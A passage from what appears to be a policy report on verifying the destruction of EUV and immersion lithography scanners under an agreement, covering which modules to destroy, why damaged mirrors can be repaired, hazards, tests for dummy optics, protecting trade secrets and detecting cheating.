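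ASML's factory contains more complete optics than a customer's warehouse. ASML builds 85 EUV scanners a year and each takes 16 weeks, so about 26 are under construction at any time. The factory also has prototypes and research machines. Dassen said ASML was moving these out of its assembly bays to make room for production, but not where they would go. Inspectors should find out whether ASML's list of 314 operating and 26 retired EUV scanners includes the prototypes and research machines.

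### Unfinished mirrors and the equipment to make them

If a set of EUV optics takes nine months to make, Zeiss will have about 64 sets in progress when it is making 85 a year. The parties have to decide at which stage a piece of glass counts as a mirror. A raw blank would save a secret workshop very little work, since telescope makers use the same materials. Once Zeiss has polished and measured a blank, most of the difficult work is done, even if the blank has no coating yet. A sensible rule would be to destroy every blank whose shape has been measured at least once, and to count and seal the rest.

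Rejected mirrors need the same treatment, because a secret programme could print with a mirror that Zeiss scrapped for having three times the permitted error. Scrap can also leave a factory through routine recycling. In 2025, ASML began a trial to recycle glass-ceramic from its Wilton site, which makes reticle stages. That material is probably unrelated to projection mirrors, but a similar arrangement at an optics factory would make it easy to remove a mirror recorded as waste.

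The equipment list should start with the interferometers and vacuum chambers that measure EUV mirrors, followed by the reflectometers that test the coatings. Polishing machines matter less because they are easier to replace. Inspectors would also have to look beyond Oberkochen. According to James, Zeiss recently added a cleanroom at Rossdorf, and inspectors would need to see what it contains.

This approach does not work as well for DUV. Zeiss's factory in Wetzlar would presumably go on making lenses for dry scanners, and a machine that can polish or measure a dry lens can probably do much of the same work on an immersion lens. Destroying these machines would stop lawful production, so the parties would have to let them run and keep inspectors at the factory permanently to count the lenses and check their designs.

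### Destroying everything or keeping the list short

The main argument for destroying the whole machine is simplicity. Negotiators would not have to agree on which modules are hard to replace, and misjudging one would do no harm. This is a serious advantage because many entries in the first table are inferred or unknown. Destroying the whole machine would also stop a state from putting old stages into new scanners of its own.

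Scrapping whole machines would not end the arguments about lists. The parties would still have to define a machine, because an EUV scanner's drive laser is on the floor below and a DUV scanner's excimer laser is a separate unit that the owner could claim as a spare. They would also need a list of modules for warehouses and repair centres, which hold no whole machines. Inspectors would still have to open each scanner and examine its optics before anyone crushed it, because the owner could have swapped the mirrors for rejects. There would also be a lot to scrap, since 350 EUV scanners at 180 tons each weigh 63,000 tons.

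Supporters of a short list point to the cost and to the lawful uses of the remaining parts, and for DUV they are right. ASML needs more than 2,000 different service parts for its older scanners, and it gets some of them by taking apart machines that customers no longer want. These older scanners include about 2,000 XT and 1,800 PAS 5500 machines, many of which make chips for cars, sensors and other ordinary products. Middleton reports that reusing a single gas-control module saves €40,000 to €50,000. Hundreds of retired immersion scanners would be a useful source of parts.

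Sparing some parts saves much less for EUV scanners. If the parties retire every EUV scanner, no lawful machine could use the stages or the drive laser. Only a parts dealer would want a scanner without its optics, so the owner would ask for about the same compensation whether or not the other parts were destroyed.

Secrecy is the other argument for a short list. Inspectors who only have to see the optics destroyed need not look closely at the stages, control electronics or software, all of which contain ASML's trade secrets. But if these modules stay intact, a rival could buy a retired scanner through an intermediary and spend years taking its stages apart, as the team in Shenzhen has done with older machines. So ASML might well prefer to have its stages destroyed behind a screen, with an inspector checking the pieces afterwards.

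These considerations favour different lists for the two kinds of scanner. For EUV, the parties lose little by destroying the projection optics, illuminator, all three stages and the drive laser, along with all their spares. The owner could keep the frames, pumps and cabling. For immersion scanners, the parties could destroy every lens and let the owner reuse most of the rest in dry scanners, provided inspectors recorded where the stages went. In a state that cannot make its own stages, it would be safer to destroy any stages that lawful scanners don't need, because the owner may have hidden some lenses.

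## Carrying out the destruction and proving it

Inspectors have to be sure that the modules they watch being destroyed are genuine and can't be repaired afterwards. The procedure proposed below draws on earlier treaties, research into repairing optics, and the records ASML already keeps about its machines.

### The procedure in order

1. The owner declares every scanner and every listed module by serial number, model and location, including spares.
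2. Inspectors compare the declaration with the records of ASML, Zeiss and the other makers.
3. The scanner prints a test pattern while inspectors watch. If it no longer works, the owner hands over its service logs and the results of its last working tests.
4. Inspectors seal the scanner before they leave the room.
5. ASML engineers take out the listed modules, and an inspector stays with each one.
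6. Inspectors test whether the modules are genuine.
7. Workers destroy the modules on the same site, if possible on the same day.
8. Inspectors weigh and photograph the debris, keep samples under seal and sign a report with the owner.
9. Inspectors return at short notice in later years to check the site, the samples and any scanners still in lawful use.

ASML has already done much of the work for the first two steps, at least for EUV. In 2026 it prepared a document for US officials that lists the serial number, customer and site of all 340 machines, according to *担心EUV光刻机流到中国！荷兰将中国半导体列为极高风险* (2026), a post on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. ASML also told the officials that it automatically detects "any interruption, abnormal behavior, or loss of connectivity" in the fleet, according to TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026). This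 monitoring will stop being useful once the scanners are switched off, because a lost connection will then be normal.

The document did not persuade the officials. As Gore-Langton points out, ASML had to prove a negative. A manufacturer's records convince only people who already trust the manufacturer, so inspectors also need to do their own physical checks.

The seals have to be hard to copy. Sandia National Laboratories in the United States developed a suitable tag for nuclear treaties, a patch of clear resin containing tiny reflective crystals. The crystals settle at random, so each tag reflects light in its own pattern, and peeling the tag off disturbs that pattern. Inspectors could put such tags across the joints between the optics and the frame, photograph them, and check them against the photographs when they return.

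Inspectors will need ASML's help to remove the modules. A support engineer trains for almost a year before working on a machine unsupervised, according to *ASML’s Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026). To make collusion harder, inspectors could choose the engineers at random from ASML's staff in other countries.

The work should take months rather than years. If one team needs five working days per EUV scanner, ten teams could finish 350 scanners in 35 weeks. At two days per immersion lens, the same teams would need about a year for 1,300 lenses. These times are guesses, and a trial on a few machines would soon improve them.

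### Why a mirror has to be broken

Removing a mirror's coating leaves the expensive part, the accurately shaped glass. The University of California's 1997 patent, *Recovery of Mo/Si multilayer coated optical substrates*, describes stripping the coating with a gas containing fluorine, which removes the oxide on top, and then one containing chlorine, which removes the molybdenum and silicon. The process hardly changed the shape or roughness of the glass, and the recoated mirrors reflected as much EUV light as before. Rigaku stripped and recoated samples five times, and they lost only 1.2 per cent of their reflectivity. Mangat, Talin and colleagues (2002), in *Recovery of Mo/Si multilayers coated LTEM substrate*, developed a similar process for reticles and considered it suitable for projection mirrors too.

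These results do not prove that a modern projection mirror would survive the treatment. *Substrate recovery of Mo-Si multilayer coated optics* (1993) gives the permitted shape error of its time as about 1 nm, roughly 20 times today's limit, so a change that was negligible in the 1990s might be serious now. Rigaku's samples also roughened from 0.19 to 0.26 nm, while Zeiss's limit for fine roughness is under 0.1 nm. But a secret programme could use worse mirrors than Zeiss sells, so the parties should assume recoating works.

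Scratching an optical surface is not enough either, because it may be repairable. *Repair method for optical elements having a coating and corresponding optical elements*, a Zeiss patent (Boehm, 2014), describes covering a damaged surface with an easily polished layer, usually 0.5 to 5 micrometres thick but up to 100, then polishing it to the right shape and adding a new reflective coating. Boehm warns that extensive reworking of the glass itself can make the right shape impossible to recover, so very deep gouges would be harder to repair.

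The owner might not even need to repair a scratch. A scratch 1 mm wide across the full width of a 450 mm mirror covers only 0.3 per cent of its surface. The scratch would scatter some light, but the owner could reduce this by blackening the scratch.

Cutting the mirror in half is safer but still leaves two large, accurate surfaces. On some mirrors, the light for each point of the image uses only part of the surface, so half a mirror might still print part of the pattern. A reasonable rule would be to break every mirror into pieces no more than 5 cm across, which means at least 80 pieces for the largest. Anyone trying to use the pieces together would have to align them to a few hundredths of a nanometre. Astronomers align the segments of large telescopes to tens of nanometres, which is hundreds of times too coarse.

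US military rules are similarly strict. The Defense Demilitarization Program Office's *Defense Demilitarization Procedural Guidance* (2022) requires workers to destroy lenses completely and reduce ceramic armour to "unrecognizable rubble". It does not count a tank as destroyed just because target practice has damaged it. Workers could also reduce mirrors to rubble after inspectors have taken their samples.

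### Lenses and collectors

The National Ignition Facility, an American fusion laboratory, regularly repairs fused silica optics damaged by its lasers. *Repair strategy for fused silica wedged focus lens with high-density filamentary damage* (Palma, Raman and colleagues, 2024) reports that technicians can treat surface damage, but that fine threads of damage inside the glass limit reuse. A repair used to take an average of 6.3 hours of work, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Automation Speeds and Smooths NIF’s Optics Recycle Loop*. Gini, Miller and colleagues (2024) found in *Impact of fused silica debris shields and enhanced mitigation techniques* that new damage starts 3.5 times as often on recycled optics as on new ones, but the laboratory still uses the recycled optics.

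A repaired pit might do more harm in a lithography lens than in these optics, because the lens has to form a much more accurate image. The parties should still require workers to break every element. A blow to the outside of the column could leave some of its 20 or more elements intact, and an owner could collect the intact elements from several columns. Workers should therefore open the column, and inspectors should count the elements, including the curved mirrors, before workers put them in the press.

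Drilling down the middle of the column would be quicker, but it might leave usable glass around the hole. The high-NA EUV optics that Bihr and colleagues describe already print with a hole in the middle of the beam.

A collector that looks ruined by tin may still be cleanable. Böwering and Meier (*In situ transformation and cleaning of tin-drop contamination on mirrors*, 2018) dripped molten tin onto small EUV mirrors, added seed grains of a brittle form of tin and cooled them to between −25 and −40°C. Within hours the drops turned brittle and cracked, and puffs of dry gas removed them. The mirror sample they measured lost only about 0.5 per cent of its reflectance.

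Some collectors may bend instead of shattering. Cymer's patent *EUV light source components and methods for producing, using and refurbishing same* includes a mirror with a metal body. Cutting such a collector into quarters would not be enough, because the pieces only have to be aligned well enough to send light through an opening a few millimetres wide, and a good workshop could do that by mounting them on a frame. Workers should cut up metal collectors and press the pieces flat.

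### Sufficient damage for each module

There seem to be no comparable repair studies for drive lasers, stages or grid plates, so this table's entries for them are based on how the parts work and which pieces are easy to buy.

| Module | Sufficient damage | Why less is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| EUV projection mirrors | Every mirror in pieces under 5 cm | Repairers can recoat or fill a damaged surface |
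| EUV illuminator | Every facet and larger mirror broken | An owner could collect intact facets from several machines |
| Collector | Glass broken; metal cut up and flattened | Large pieces could still focus the light |
| Drive laser | Seed laser, isolators and every amplifier vessel cut through | Replacement mirrors and windows are easy to buy |
| Immersion lens | Every lens and mirror in pieces under 5 cm | Repairers can polish out surface damage |
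| Excimer laser, if listed | Chamber walls, electrodes and line-narrowing grating cut through | Technicians routinely replace worn electrodes |
| Stages | Clamps, mirror blocks and position sensors broken, coils cut | Many firms could make new coils |
| Grid plates | Pieces under 5 cm | Software could correct for a crack between two large pieces |

### Hazards

Technicians must make some modules safe before cutting them. The EUV source vessel contains hydrogen, which can explode when mixed with air, and may contain traces of tin hydride, a toxic gas. Technicians should let the tin cool, release the pressure in the droplet generator and flush the vessel with nitrogen, sending the exhaust through a filter that traps tin compounds.

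An excimer laser chamber contains fluorine under pressure, and the dust inside can release hydrogen fluoride, a corrosive poison, if it gets wet. Laser technicians already empty and flush a chamber whenever they replace one. The Demilitarization Program Office's rules for pressurised gun parts would suit this work, since they require qualified staff to release the pressure and leave the valves open during cutting.

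Many infrared laser windows are made of zinc selenide, which gives off poisonous dust if it breaks, so technicians should remove them whole and destroy them separately. The magnet plates under a stage can crush a hand. Glass dust damages the lungs, so workers should wet the glass before crushing it.

An owner could use these hazards as an excuse to keep inspectors out of the room. Inspectors should bring their own protective equipment, and should watch through a window or their own cameras when nobody can safely stand nearby.

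### How to tell real optics from dummies and rejects

Convincing dummy mirrors already exist. Bihr and colleagues show projection optics at Zeiss fitted with aluminium dummies in place of mirrors so that staff can test the rest of the assembly. Aluminium is about 7 per cent denser than Zerodur, the glass-ceramic in many EUV mirrors, so a solid copy of a 30 kg mirror would weigh about 32 kg. A forger could remove the extra weight by drilling a few holes in the back.

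Each possible test has a weakness:

| Test | What it detects | What it can miss | Secrets revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight and size | Crude dummies | Carefully weighted dummies, all rejects | Almost none |
| Serial numbers and markings | Careless substitutions | Forged or transferred labels | Almost none |
| Reflectivity at 13.5 nm | Dummies and uncoated glass | Rejects with a good coating | Some details of the coating |
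| Printing a test pattern | Optics too poor to use | Mediocre optics | Little beyond published performance |
| Interferometry | Surfaces with the wrong shape | Very little, if the instrument is honest | The exact shape |
| A witness from the maker | Unfamiliar parts or construction | Anything the witness agrees to hide | None to the maker |
| Examining the broken pieces | Dummies and rough glass | Errors in the overall shape | Some details of the coating |

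Measuring EUV reflectivity is a good way to detect dummy mirrors because aluminium and bare glass reflect almost no EUV light when it hits them head-on. Measuring a few points on each mirror is enough. The full collector map that Feigl and colleagues describe required measurements at 3,360 points in a Berlin laboratory, and a map that detailed would reveal how the coating varies across the mirror. The Cymer patent suggests estimating a mirror's condition from its reflection at other wavelengths. This would be easier in a chip factory, but a forger could choose a coating that looked right at those wavelengths.

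The printing test is the best place to start with a working scanner. Inspectors should bring several reticles and their own marked wafers, and choose the reticle on the spot so that the owner cannot prepare a wafer elsewhere. They should then measure the printed lines with an electron microscope they have checked. A scanner whose six mirrors were all rejects with surface errors of 1 nm could not print fine lines, because its wavefront error would be 2 × √6 ≈ 4.9 nm, more than a third of the wavelength.

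Better rejects might pass. But if a state presents six mirrors good enough to print with, it gives up a set that it could have used, so replacing a whole set gains it little. Replacing one mirror in each scanner would be more worthwhile. Suppose the state puts in a reject with a surface error of 0.3 nm and keeps the good mirror. With five normal mirrors at 0.05 nm, the wavefront error is

√(5 × (2 × 0.05)² + (2 × 0.3)²) ≈ 0.64 nm

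That is slightly better than six mirrors at 0.14 nm, the quality of Zeiss's development scanner, so the machine would probably still print. The state could collect a complete good set by taking a different mirror from each of six scanners. To catch this, inspectors need to measure the wavefront error as well as examine the printed lines. The wavefront error would have risen from about 0.25 to 0.64 nm, and the loss of light from the centre of each image point from about 1 to 9 per cent. ASML's scanners can measure the wavefront at the wafer with built-in sensors, and inspectors can check those readings against the printed wafers.

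Scanners that no longer work, including the 26 retired ones, should have their mirrors measured by interferometry unless the owner can repair the scanner for a printing test. For the rest of the fleet, measuring a random sample may be enough. Suppose that 5 of 350 mirror sets are false and would pass every simpler test. If inspectors measure 70 sets chosen at random, they have about a two in three chance of finding at least one false set. If they measure 175, the chance is 97 per cent.

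A printed pattern with lines of about 40 nm is good evidence that a scanner has an immersion lens, because Zeiss's best dry lens only reaches 55 nm. Inspectors must make sure the scanner prints the pattern in one exposure, since multipatterning could produce the same lines with a worse lens.

### Protecting trade secrets

A full interferometer map of a mirror would reveal its exact shape, and the small remaining errors might show what kind of tool polished it. Harack and colleagues describe this conflict as a tradeoff between transparency and security. The danger is limited because a rival with the map would know what shape to aim for but would still have to learn to polish a mirror to that shape. Gilli and colleagues argue that access to a machine can speed up work on particular components but cannot provide the experience needed to build and run the whole system.

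Methods for confirming that a nuclear warhead is real without revealing its design to inspectors could reduce the risk further. One method puts a sealed computer between the detector and the inspector, so that the inspector sees only a green or red light.

In 2014, physicists at Princeton proposed another method, which never records the secret. Suppose a beam of neutrons passing through a real warhead would give 300 counts in one detector and 700 in another. The owner secretly loads the detectors beforehand with 700 and 300 counts, so a real warhead brings both to 1,000, which reveals nothing about its design. A fake that gave 500 counts in each would bring them to 1,200 and 800. The owner could cheat by loading counts that suit the fake, so inspectors choose at random which loaded detectors to use on the warhead in question and which to use on one they already trust.

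Mirrors could be tested in a similar way. Opticians often test a curved mirror with a hologram that turns the light from a perfect surface into a flat wave, so the instrument shows only how far the mirror differs from its design. Zeiss could keep the hologram in a sealed box, and a computer could show inspectors a single number for the size of the error. Inspectors could check the box by having it measure a known reject and a mirror from a scanner that had just passed the printing test, without telling the operator which was which.

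This would be simpler than testing warheads because the mirror emits no radiation and workers will destroy it anyway. But the instrument would need a vacuum chamber and a hologram for each type of mirror, and both sides would have to trust its computer. The instrument makes sense at one or two central sites, for the random sample and the broken scanners. Elsewhere, the printing test and a few reflectivity readings would reveal much less and cost less.

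Hiding the stages and electronics behind a screen while they are destroyed is enough if inspectors check the serial numbers first and the pieces afterwards. The inspectors could also lock their photographs in an on-site safe that opens only with keys from both sides.

### How cheating would show

If a state replaced a scanner's optics months before declaring them, the scanner would look normal on the day of inspection, but the change might still be visible in its logs. Each set of mirrors has its own pattern of small errors, so installing another set changes the wavefront pattern even if the total error stays the same. A sudden change in this pattern with no matching repair in ASML's records would be a reason to measure every mirror. Inspectors should ask for logs going back several years before the agreement. They should also interview the technicians, because replacing the optics takes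 several people.

An insider at Zeiss or ASML could delete a set of optics from the records or falsely list it as scrapped. Other companies would still have records of it, such as the supplier's invoice for the glass, the transport papers and the customer's delivery receipt. Inspectors should compare these records for every set and ask to see the remains of any set listed as scrapped.

The makers can make later changes to their records detectable without publishing them. On the day of signing, each maker runs its complete list through a hash function, a calculation that turns a file into a short code, and gives the code to all parties. Changing even one serial number afterwards would produce a different code. The maker should add a long random number to the list first, so that nobody can check guesses about its contents against the code. Hashing does not detect changes the insider made before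 signing, which is why the outside records matter.

Some mismatches will be innocent. If clerks made a mistake in 2 per cent of the records for 350 sets, inspectors would find seven errors even if nobody cheated. A module whose record doesn't match should stay under seal until someone explains the error, and inspectors should look for patterns, such as several errors involving the same employee or warehouse.

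Inspectors could also detect faked destruction from the debris. If the mirrors weighed 200 kg before workers broke them, the pieces should weigh 200 kg too. Inspectors can examine a few pieces from each mirror under an electron microscope, where a real coating appears as dozens of layer pairs, each about 7 nm thick. The US military manual DoD (2022) lists certification and verification among the steps before sensitive property leaves the department's control. Scanner debris should likewise stay on the site until both sides have signed.

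Delay is the easiest way to cheat because the owner can always find an excuse, such as a safety review or a shortage of engineers. Meanwhile, every sealed scanner still has working optics. A state that has 100 scanners and destroys the optics in three a week could leave the agreement after 17 weeks with 49 working machines. The parties could require owners to destroy a scanner's optics within 30 days after it is sealed, and inspectors would report every missed deadline to all parties.

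They could also reduce the risk by first destroying one mirror from every set. Once each scanner has passed its printing test, engineers would remove the same mirror from each and workers would break it, leaving the other five for later. The owner could not combine the remaining mirrors into a working set, because every set would lack the same one. This would be easiest with high-NA optics, whose mirror modules technicians can exchange separately. For low-NA optics, ASML would have to show whether engineers can reach one mirror without removing the whole set.
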